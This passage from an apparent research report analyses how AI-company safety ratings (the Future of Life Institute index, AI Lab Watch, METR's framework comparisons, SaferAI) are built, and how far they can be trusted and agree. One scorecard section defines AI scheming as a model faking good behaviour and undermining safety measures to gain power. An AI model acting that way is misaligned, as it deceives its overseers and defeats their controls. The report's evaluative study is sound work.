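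These descriptions combine how well a company tests with how much harm its models could do. An A requires excellent evaluations and independent review, but also "no serious harm potential". On a literal reading, a company would not qualify if its excellent testing found that its model could help someone build a weapon. This could lower the grades of the companies with the most capable models, however good their testing is. No company lost an A for this reason this time, since the sheets show no company with an independent review of its safety evaluations.

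Reviewers also decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. Take an invented company whose own testing deserves a B+ (3.3 points) and whose use of outside testers deserves a D+ (1.3 points). A reviewer who gives two thirds of the weight to the company's own testing gets

$\frac{2}{3} \times 3.3 + \frac{1}{3} \times 1.3 \approx 2.6$

and a reviewer with the opposite weights gets 2.0. They agree on all the facts, but the letters closest to their results are a B- and a C.

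Discretion is useful because experts can respond to details that a fixed formula would miss, such as a test that looks impressive but measures the wrong thing. The institute concedes, though, that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments and that discretion makes it harder to keep grades consistent between reviewers and domains.

### From letters to a score

Once the grades are in, the calculation is simple. The institute converts each letter to points, averages the reviewers' grades within a domain, and then averages the six domains. If $g_{dr}$ is the grade that reviewer $r$ gives a company in domain $d$, and $n_d$ reviewers grade that domain, the company's score is

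$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{dr}\right)$

The table gives the results from the Future of Life Institute, with scores from the previous edition for comparison.

| Company | Score | Grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score, Dec. 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.67 |
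| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.08 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.98 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 1.02 |
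| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- | not graded |

Anthropic's six letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, which gives

$\frac{2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3}{6} = 2.55$

The published score is 2.66. It is higher than a score calculated from the letter grades because the institute averages the domain scores before converting them to letters, which lose some of the detail.

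The published score is higher than the average of the letter grades for all nine companies, by between 0.06 points for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, we would expect some scores to be below the average, so it evidently rounds down. Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+, although a B- is worth 2.7, and xAI's 0.65 counts as an F, although a D- is worth 0.7.

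The report has two different grades for OpenAI's score of 2.28, a C in the table and a C+ in the text of the results chapter. The C is consistent with the other grades, which are also rounded down, because a C+ needs 2.3. The C+ can't be the result of rounding to the nearest letter, because the same sentence would then have given Anthropic a B-. It's more likely to be a mistake, and Axios reported the C.

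A researcher should therefore use the numerical scores where they exist. The institute's table has a downward arrow for OpenAI, whose score fell 0.03 points and crossed a grade boundary, but no arrow for Google DeepMind, whose score fell 0.07 points without crossing one. The report gives only letter grades for single domains, so anyone studying risk assessment alone has to accept the rounding. All three leaders have a C+ in risk assessment, yet the institute ranks OpenAI first, presumably using the unrounded averages.

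It's also safer to copy the scores from the report than from news coverage. NDTV's story, for example, swaps DeepSeek and Z.ai, listing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

### What changed between editions

The first edition, from late 2024, graded six companies. Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) got a D+ or lower, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the third edition, graded eight companies on 35 indicators. The Summer 2026 edition added Mistral and two indicators under current harms, on how companies respond to serious incidents and how they govern military use of their models.

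Adding a company can shift a group's average even if no company has changed its practices. The five weak-tie developers that appear in both of the last two editions averaged 0.84 in Summer 2026, but the average falls to 0.75 with Mistral included. A study of changes over time should compare the same companies in every edition.

Ranks are even less reliable. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but only 0.19 points had separated fourth place from eighth in December. Meta would have finished fourth even without its 0.22-point gain, because every company that had been near its old score of 1.10 fell below 0.9. DeepSeek dropped only one place, although it lost 0.55 points, slightly more than xAI's 0.52.

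The opposite happened with Anthropic, whose score barely changed even though its grade changed in every domain. Its grades rose in current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance, but fell from B to C+ in risk assessment and from A- to B+ in information sharing. The rise in safety frameworks, from C+ to B-, is surprising because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally since the previous edition, and the panel criticised it for doing so. Reviewers presumably thought that improvements elsewhere in the framework outweighed this, but their weights are unknown.

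Risk assessment got worse for most of the industry, at least according to the grades.

| Company | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |

Companies may have tested less. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7, the model in the latest sheets. No company ran such a trial on the model the institute assessed. But reviewers may also expect more now, or a change in the panel may have made it stricter. Trager is new, and the institute says only that the rest of the panel is "largely unchanged". The index can't separate these explanations, because nobody regraded the old evidence by the new standard.

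Equal strictness towards every company usually cancels out of the difference $D$, as it mostly does with SaferAI's markers, but here it doesn't because grades can't go below F. In existential safety, six of the nine companies, all weak-tie developers, already have an F. A stricter panel can lower the grades of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has little room to lower the others, so the gap shrinks without any change in what the companies do. A more lenient panel could widen it in the same way.

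### What outsiders cannot check

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. This protects reviewers from pressure by companies and perhaps makes them more candid. But outside researchers can't calculate how much the reviewers agree, and without that they can't tell whether a difference of 0.2 points is meaningful.

The published scores contain some evidence that reviewers disagreed. Mistral got an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth. Its overall score of 0.33 is the average of the six domain scores, so they add up to about 2 points. The D- accounts for less than 1 point, so at least about 1 point must come from the domains graded F. An F covers only scores below 0.7, so at least two of those domains must have averages above zero. No letter grade is worth between 0 and 0.7 points, so in those domains some reviewers must have given an F and others a higher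 grade.

This shows that reviewers disagreed about Mistral, but not by how much, or whether they disagreed more about some companies than others. Researchers also can't tell whether one harsh or generous reviewer produced a result. If four people grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score rises by 0.04 points, which is more than OpenAI's score fell between the last two editions. If one reviewer did this in all six domains, the overall score would rise by 0.25 points.

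Because reviewers weight the indicators at their own discretion, a researcher cannot remove a single indicator from the score. She might want to do so if she thinks one is contaminated, as the indicator on support for outside safety researchers may be. But the institute publishes no grades for single indicators, and each reviewer may have given that one a lot of weight or none at all. She can only drop the entire existential safety domain, along with three other indicators that she might want to keep. With SaferAI's ratings, she could remove one criterion and recalculate every total.

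She could instead have new reviewers grade the evidence again. The grading sheets and the companies' survey answers are public, so she could remove the suspect indicators and hide company names where possible. If she published each reviewer's grades, others could measure how much the reviewers agreed. She would then know how each grade was reached, though her panel would still depend on what the companies chose to disclose, and experts would recognise many companies from the names of their models and tests.

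## What do AI Lab Watch and the unscored comparisons record?

AI Lab Watch records how one analyst judged what companies were doing about extreme risks. METR's unscored comparison quotes company frameworks under nine headings and lists which frameworks include something on each. A researcher could use AI Lab Watch's percentages directly in a study but would have to build a measure from METR's lists.

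### One person's scorecard

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. He listed steps AI developers could take to reduce extreme risks and scored several developers against the list. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He worked from public information, partly out of necessity. According to his *Questions for labs* (2024), he sent questions to several companies the week before the launch and got almost no replies.

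Stein-Perlman had first hoped to attract public attention, but decided shortly before the launch that he wasn't on track to get it. He told a commenter that a scorecard for the public would need more widely accepted criteria with less focus on existential risk, the backing of a credible organisation, and recognised experts following a set process. He expected someone else to make one soon. The Future of Life Institute's first index came out later that year.

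Readers raised two objections that matter for comparing companies, the first about security. A commenter, Dan H, thought Google protected its assets better than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had far more experience. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but said he couldn't find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it. A company that keeps its excellent security secret will therefore score badly, and this probably lowers the scores of large technology companies most.

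The second objection, on the forum LessWrong, was that the scorecard penalised companies for releasing model weights. Some criteria called for measures such as checking customers' identities, which no developer can enforce once anyone can download the model, so a company that released a harmless model after a careful assessment would still lose points. It could satisfy the main criterion on deployment, as long as some specific result in its risk assessments would make it stop releasing weights. Stein-Perlman agreed that the penalty was a flaw. He suggested also giving companies credit for showing that they were ready to introduce measures like identity checks at a stated level of capability, though he doubted that the change would affect any company's score at the time.

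In an influence study, a penalty for open release would fall mostly on the weak-tie group, which includes Meta and DeepSeek. Some people in the safety community consider open release of powerful models dangerous and think a safety score should penalize it. A researcher who disagrees would have to remove the penalty before comparing the groups.

### The rebuilt scorecard

Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard in May 2025 and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he had redone the content from scratch. The 2024 and 2025 scores therefore don't form a trend. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so the new version covers only a few months. The table shows AI Lab Watch's scores as of 13 July 2025, in percent.

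| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preventing scheming | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Preventing misuse | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
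| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall** | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Scheming here means that a model fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. The standard for extreme security is also far beyond current practice. Under it, a company should be preparing to protect its models from the world's best-resourced hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research.

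Risk assessment has the largest weight. To score well, a company should run dangerous capability evaluations and uplift trials, and prepare ways to check whether its models will behave well when the stakes are high. Stein-Perlman divides the category into criteria, scores each company on each one, and weights the criteria by their importance for safety and by how informative they are about a company.

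His earlier checklist, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024), suggests what he looks for, though the scorecard's criteria may differ. Under the checklist, a developer should turn each capability threshold into a score on a test. Before releasing a model, it should also offer outside evaluators access to a version that doesn't refuse requests and has no filters, and let them publish what they find.

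Anthropic's 44% in risk assessment contributes $0.27 \times 44 \approx 11.9$ points to its total. If we add the other categories in the same way, we get

$11.9 + 0.6 + 9.5 + 1.4 + 0.4 + 2.8 + 0.8 = 27.4$

which matches the published 27%. More than three quarters of the total comes from risk assessment and from boosting safety research. The categories on scheming, misuse and extreme security make up 45% of the weight, but no company scores above 12% in any of them, so they do little to separate one company from another.

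The order at the bottom of the table depends on small amounts of evidence. Meta gets 3.9 of its 4.6 points from boosting safety research, and xAI gets 2.2 of its 2.9 from sharing information. Boosting safety research also includes mentoring outside safety researchers and giving them deep access to models, so it is likely a contaminated indicator.

The scores of 0% and 1% in risk assessment are also hard to interpret. One reader in 2024 was surprised to see Microsoft at 1%, since it had promised to check its models for hazards when it signed the White House's voluntary commitments. Microsoft also scored close to zero in the rebuilt version of the scorecard. As with the Future of Life Institute's "Not Mentioned" entries, a low score could reflect poor disclosure rather than poor practice.

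### What would 100% mean?

Stein-Perlman wrote in the scorecard's introduction, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and he calls the scores and weights largely judgment calls. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed real information, that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute, and that he didn't know how to make them less prominent without losing their value. Habryka, who helped design the site, thought the numbers mainly helped readers find the interesting parts of a large amount of prose.

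Another commenter, Anders Lindström, called it silly to give a score based on guesswork. He asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered him.

A company would get 100% if it did everything on Stein-Perlman's list to the standard he had in mind. Judging by the scorecard's design, Anthropic's 27% means that it had earned about a quarter of the available credit, as he weighted it. It doesn't mean that Anthropic was 27% safe or that its risks were 27% lower. The scores also don't show that Anthropic was nine times as good as Microsoft, because adding a few easy items to the list would have raised both scores and made the ratio much smaller.

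I think Lindström's objection matters less for an influence study than for a reader who wants to know whether a company is safe. The study needs only differences between companies, and using a single scorer helps keep those consistent, as at SaferAI. A second analyst would still have to rescore some of the evidence, starting with risk assessment because of its weight, to show how much the scores depend on Stein-Perlman's judgment. Stein-Perlman also started a companion site on companies' evaluations, which AI Lab Watch announced with the new scorecard. The site may be more useful than the percentages for studying testing.

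### Company texts side by side

METR's comparison doesn't raise the question of what 100% means, since it marks only whether an element is present. The METR edition of August 2024 covered three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and METR updated it that November. By March 2025, the METR comparison covered twelve. The latest edition, which METR dates to 9 December 2025, covers the same twelve companies with newer versions of some of their frameworks. It compares nine elements:

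- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards for deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- drawing out a model's full capabilities in evaluations
- the timing and frequency of evaluations
- accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders
- a process for updating the policy

For each element, METR explains the idea and quotes the relevant passages company by company. The table paraphrases one biological or broader weapons threshold from each of five frameworks in METR's December 2025 edition. Some of these companies have further thresholds, such as one for helping experts create new kinds of weapons.

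| Developer | Whom the model would help | What they could do with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Create or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and deploy it |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" with such a weapon |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |
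| Magic | A malicious non-expert | Synthesise a viable pandemic agent |
| Microsoft | Someone with medium skills, such as a science education | Develop and deliver a known weapon of the kinds Anthropic lists |

METR doesn't say which of these thresholds is strictest, and it's hard to tell. Anthropic's requires the model to "significantly help", and Microsoft's requires "meaningful uplift". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of such wording, including that reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold of "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework. Two companies could adopt the same wording but act on it at quite different levels of capability.

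Two other comparisons are less useful for assigning codes to companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers across the field assess dangerous capabilities, but doesn't set out any one company's methods. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, including Stein-Perlman, reviewed six companies' policies against a list of 42 recommended practices that the British government released in October 2023. They found that leading companies fell short.

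### From quotations to a yes-or-no table

METR has already done a first version of the coding. Its summary table lists which frameworks contain each element, so a researcher can score each company by counting the elements in its framework. I have done this for the two editions that cover twelve companies.

| Developer | March 2025 | December 2025 | Missing in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42, Microsoft | 9 each | 9 each | None |
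| Meta | 8 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | 7 | Halting deployment, full capabilities |
| xAI | 5 | 6 | Halting development, full capabilities, evaluation timing |
| Naver | 5 | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, full capabilities |
| NVIDIA | 3 | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, full capabilities, evaluation timing |
| Cohere | 3 | 4 | Thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, full capabilities, evaluation timing |

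With the illustrative split, the strong-tie developers average 9 elements both times. The weak-tie developers rise from 6.3 to 6.9, so the gap $D$ narrows from 2.7 to 2.1, and the rest of the industry seems to be catching up.

Most of that is probably due to METR reading the same documents differently. Seven of the 108 entries changed between editions. Three belong to xAI, which had replaced its draft framework with a new version. The other four belong to Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere, and SaferAI's researchers don't list any of these companies among those that updated their frameworks during SaferAI's scoring that year. If those four entries had stayed as they were in March, the gap would have narrowed by only 0.1.

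A more basic problem with the comparison is that METR found the nine elements by looking for what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, and then checked whether the nine later frameworks contained them. The three strong-tie developers in the illustrative split therefore score 9 by construction. The other companies can match that score but can't beat it, however good their additional provisions are. In SaferAI's ratings, companies outside the frontier sometimes write the best passage on a criterion. This method would miss any such passage on a subject outside the nine elements.

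A researcher who wanted a better table could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the elements without looking at which companies have them, for instance from risk management standards in other industries.
2. Define the minimum text for a "yes". For a capability threshold, the framework might have to name a dangerous ability and state what the company must do when a model reaches it.
3. Remove the company names and have two people code every framework separately.
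4. Measure their agreement, then settle the differences and record the reasons.
5. Code every dated version of each framework, so that changes in a company's score reflect changes in its text.

For the fourth step, the share of matching entries isn't enough. When most entries are "yes", two people who guessed would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

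Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching entries and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder answers "yes". As a rough illustration, we can treat METR's two editions as two coders. They match on 101 of 108 entries, or 94%, compared with 68% expected by chance. Kappa is about 0.80, which is usually considered good. Independent coders would probably agree less often, since METR's staff presumably started from their earlier table. However, some of the seven changes reflect new text rather than disagreement.

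### What the table keeps and what it loses

A yes-or-no table records adoption well. It shows which companies have published a framework and which standard parts they included, and the documents' dates show when they did so. xAI and Cohere dated theirs February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. A study of timing would have to separate the effect of that deadline from the effect of close ties. It should also use each company's own publication dates, because METR's editions show only when METR included a framework.

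The quotations also preserve shared wording, which may be the most useful evidence here for studying influence. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds". OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft's later framework uses the same four levels. These similarities suggest that ideas spread from strong-tie to weak-tie developers, which is the shared influence that $D$ misses. They don't show how the ideas spread, though. Companies could have copied from each other or from a common source, such as METR. *Published company policies*, by METR, links to example frameworks that METR wrote, and METR offers to help companies with theirs.

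Newer documents are also less informative about influence because laws now require some of the same elements. The December edition quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds. If the comparison records a "yes" for thresholds for such a company, that may show only that the company is complying with the law.

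The table records little about how strong a commitment is. xAI gets a "yes" for thresholds that it "may utilize", and so does Amazon for a promise that it "will apply appropriate safeguards". A framework can also cover fewer risks without changing its entries in the table. METR's March edition lists persuasion among the risks in OpenAI's framework, and the December edition, which covers OpenAI's next version, doesn't, but OpenAI has all nine elements in both. Anthropic no longer has a unilateral pause commitment, but a coder would still enter a "yes" for halting development if version 3.0 had any conditions for a pause. A researcher could use three levels instead of two, with separate codes for "may" and "will", but she would then be making the kind of judgment that SaferAI makes.

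Like SaferAI's scores, the table captures only documentary form, so it doesn't show whether a company kept its word.

Companies without a framework have no text to code. The researcher can leave them out or give them a 0 on every element, since they have adopted none. If she gives zeros to the eight developers listed at the start of this report as having published no framework, the weak-tie average falls from 6.9 to 3.6 and the gap grows from 2.1 to 5.4. I would report the results both with and without these companies, because zeros are accurate for adoption but not for safety practice. Some companies have also made commitments that a table of published frameworks leaves out. Pistillo notes that seventeen Chinese developers signed their own voluntary safety commitments in 2024, including one to build mechanisms for managing risk.

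## Do the ratings agree with one another?

SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch all put Anthropic first, and none puts Meta or xAI in the top two. They disagree about the middle of the ranking, especially about Google DeepMind and Meta. Only five companies have scores from all three, which is too few to show how well the raters agree in general.

### Meta above Google DeepMind

The clearest disagreement, which Stelling and colleagues point out, is over how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues quote AI Lab Watch's scores as 5% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind, though AI Lab Watch's score for Google DeepMind was 21% by July 2025. The Future of Life Institute also rates Google DeepMind higher than Meta. This matters for an influence study because Google DeepMind is a strong-tie developer in the illustrative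 split and Meta is a weak-tie one.

Their main explanation is that SaferAI scores only the commitments in a framework, while the other raters also count things like safety research and model reports. SaferAI's own rankings support this. In October 2024, when it still counted research and system cards, SaferAI ranked Google DeepMind second. Google DeepMind fell behind Meta once SaferAI scored only frameworks, although the criteria changed at the same time.

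Stelling and colleagues also give reasons from the texts. Meta commits more explicitly to modelling how its risks could lead to harm and describes monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind uses more hedged wording.

These reasons fit the scores less well. Meta has the highest mark of the twelve developers for risk modelling, 41%, but risk modelling is part of risk identification, where Meta leads Google DeepMind by only one point, 23% to 22%. Monitoring is part of risk treatment, where Google DeepMind is seven points ahead. Meta's overall lead comes mostly from its leads of six points in risk analysis and four points in governance.

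### Rank correlations

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two raters rank the same companies. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

The table ranks the five companies by each rater's scores. The two Future of Life Institute columns show the last two editions of its index. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked the companies in the same order as the December edition.

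| Company | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute, Dec. 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If $d$ is the difference between a company's two ranks and $n$ is the number of companies, the correlation is

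$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$

Between SaferAI and the December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI have the same ranks, Google DeepMind and xAI differ by one place, and Meta differs by two. The squared differences add up to $0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6$, so

$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.7$

In the July 2026 index, only Google DeepMind and Meta have different ranks from SaferAI's, by one place each. The squares add up to 2, and the correlation is

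$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$

The next table repeats this for each pair of ratings. The third column shows how often two raters would agree at least this well if they ordered the companies at random. The last column leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Pair | Correlation | Chance of agreeing this well at random | Correlation without Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and December 2025 index | 0.7 | 12% | −0.5 |
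| SaferAI and July 2026 index | 0.9 | 4% | 0.5 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 0.7 | 12% | 0.5 |
| AI Lab Watch and December 2025 index | 0.8 | 7% | 0.5 |
| AI Lab Watch and July 2026 index | 0.9 | 4% | 1.0 |
| The two editions of the index | 0.9 | 4% | 0.5 |

The correlations look high, but with only five companies they are weak evidence of agreement. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those have a correlation of at least 0.7 with any given order, so a random order would reach 0.7 about 12% of the time. It would reach 0.9 only about 4% of the time, but even that isn't strong evidence, because the 0.9 is the highest of several correlations. These percentages also only help rule out random ordering, which nobody suspects here. A rank correlation can't show whether the ratings agree closely enough for a study to reach the same result with any of them, which is what a researcher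 needs to know.

Single correlations also depend on small differences in scores. If SaferAI had given Google DeepMind two more points, its ranking would match the July 2026 index exactly, and the correlation would rise from 0.9 to 1. The correlation rose from 0.7 to 0.9 between editions of the index because Meta and xAI swapped places in the index. SaferAI's scores are the same in both calculations, so the increase doesn't mean that the raters now judge companies more similarly. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so a researcher should repeat the calculation with the new scores.

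Much of the agreement comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which SaferAI and the index both rank first and second. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 for the July index and from 0.7 to −0.5 for the December index. Three companies can be ranked in only six orders, so these figures are even less reliable than those for all five, but they show that SaferAI and the index agree much less about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI than the full correlations suggest.

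Adding a company that both raters place last can raise the correlation between two ratings. AI Lab Watch and the December index both score DeepSeek below the other five companies. Including it raises their correlation from 0.8 to 0.89, although the raters disagree about the other five exactly as much as before. A high correlation over a wide range of companies can therefore hide disagreement about the ones in the middle.

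### Evidence the raters share

The raters didn't work separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they judged the companies correctly. The Future of Life Institute bases its safety frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and also used the evidence behind SaferAI's assessment. Its list of safety research starts from AI Lab Watch's and adds newer papers and companies that AI Lab Watch doesn't cover.

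If the indicators within each domain had equal weight, the four framework indicators and the one on safety research would make up about 21% of the index. The raters also read many of the same company documents and use each other's findings in smaller ways. For example, Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the claim that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

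Because the raters share evidence, they can make the same mistake. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a passage in a company's framework, they would rate the company too low, and the institute's reviewers might never see the passage either. In that case, the two ratings would agree, but both would be too low.

However, the institute's reviewers don't simply copy SaferAI's order. In the safety frameworks domain, where the two use the same indicators, the reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- in July 2026. If we drop that domain and add up the letter grades in the other five domains, the overall July order of the five companies stays the same, and so does the correlation of 0.9 with SaferAI. The shared framework evidence still makes the agreement less informative.

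### A comparison with sustainability ratings

Investors have faced a similar problem for longer. Several agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, such as emissions, labour practices and board independence. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) examined why these ratings differ so much by comparing six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms, mainly using data from 2014.

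The correlations between pairs of ESG rating agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The paper gives a correlation of 0.99 for credit ratings. A credit rating has a fairly clear target, the probability that a borrower will default. ESG agencies must each define good performance, and they rely on reports that companies often write voluntarily. Raters of AI safety practices are in much the same position.

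Berg and colleagues used ordinary correlations, which reflect how far apart the scores are as well as their order. For the five AI companies, the same method gives correlations of 0.72 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, 0.87 between SaferAI and the July 2026 index, and 0.94 between AI Lab Watch and that index. The average is 0.84, well above the ESG average.

Closer agreement among AI safety raters doesn't mean that they are more reliable than ESG agencies. The five AI companies include clear leaders and laggards, which makes agreement easier, while the ESG sample of 924 firms contains many average ones. The ESG agencies also disagreed most about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30.

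To explain the disagreement, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and product safety. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category and then estimated how much weight the agency gave to each category. In simplified form, agency $k$ gives firm $f$ the rating

$R_{fk} = \sum_j w_{kj}C_{fkj}$

where $C_{fkj}$ is the firm's score in category $j$ and $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that category. These estimates reproduced the agencies' actual ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%. Two ratings of the same firm can then differ for three reasons:

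- **Scope:** the agencies include different categories. One might consider lobbying while another ignores it.
- **Measurement:** they judge the same category differently. One might judge labour practices by how many workers leave, and another by how many lawsuits workers bring.
- **Weight:** they agree on the category scores but disagree about how much each category matters.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The results held up with a different set of categories and in a repeat of the analysis for 2017 without one of the agencies. Agreeing on weights would therefore have made little difference, and agreeing on what to include would still have left measurement, the largest source of disagreement.

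Some of the measurement differences followed a pattern in which an agency that gave a firm a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others too. Berg and colleagues call this a rater effect, or halo effect. It explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after they accounted for which firm and category an agency was scoring.

The Future of Life Institute's index could have the same problem. In December 2025, Anthropic had the best score in all six domains. It may have been the best in each one, or the reviewers' good overall impression of the company may have raised its grades in domains where its practice was weaker. Outsiders can't test this without the individual reviewers' grades. The risk is somewhat lower at SaferAI, where two researchers divided the dimensions between them.

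Ratings can be useful even when they disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores contain useful information, particularly about stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because that would lock in an imperfect measure that firms could manipulate. The same concern applies to AI safety raters. If they adopted each other's indicators, their scores would probably agree more, but partly because they shared the same flaws.

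### Why the raters order Meta and Google DeepMind differently

Much of Google DeepMind's lead in the broader ratings comes from categories that credit work outside the frameworks. In AI Lab Watch's scores, two such categories make up 70% of its unrounded lead of 16.4 points. Risk assessment contributes $0.27 \times (29 - 1) \approx 7.6$ points, and boosting safety research contributes $0.14 \times (56 - 28) \approx 3.9$.

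The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.3 grade points in safety frameworks but by an average of about 1.0 in the other five domains.

However, the gap between the institute panel's grades for the two frameworks has changed a lot from one edition to the next. In July 2025, both companies got a D+ for their frameworks. In December, Google DeepMind got a C+ and Meta got another D+. Google DeepMind had updated its framework in the meantime, but SaferAI gave the new version a lower mark for its thresholds. This disagreement is about the frameworks themselves, so scope can't explain it.

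The ratings probably disagree partly because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company could define a clear threshold, set it too high to catch a dangerous model in time, and still score well. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute described Meta's framework as relatively comprehensive and noted that only Meta had thresholds based on outcomes, but it found that Meta had set the trigger for protective measures too high. A rater looking for clear thresholds would therefore score Meta higher than one asking whether those thresholds would prevent harm.

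Weighting could also matter here, because Meta's lead at SaferAI is small. Google DeepMind does better than Meta only in risk treatment, which makes up 25% of the score. If SaferAI raised that to 35% and divided the rest equally between the other three dimensions, Google DeepMind would move ahead with the same marks. The institute's reviewers may have done something similar with their own weights, which are unpublished.

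We therefore can't divide this disagreement into exact percentages as Berg and colleagues did. Scope seems to be the main reason the overall scores differ, whereas measurement was the main reason the ESG ratings did. A researcher could remove most of the difference in scope by comparing SaferAI's scores only with the institute's safety frameworks grades. She would still have to decide whether Meta should get credit for stating a threshold clearly if it is too high.

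## Do the raters' ties to the AI safety community bias the comparison?

All four rating efforts come from people who work on catastrophic risk from AI. If they share a bias towards companies close to the safety community, comparing their ratings with one another won't reveal it. This bias could come from four sources: the subjects raters choose to grade, indicators that record ties to the community, advice that raters give to the companies they rate, and the raters' personnel and funding.

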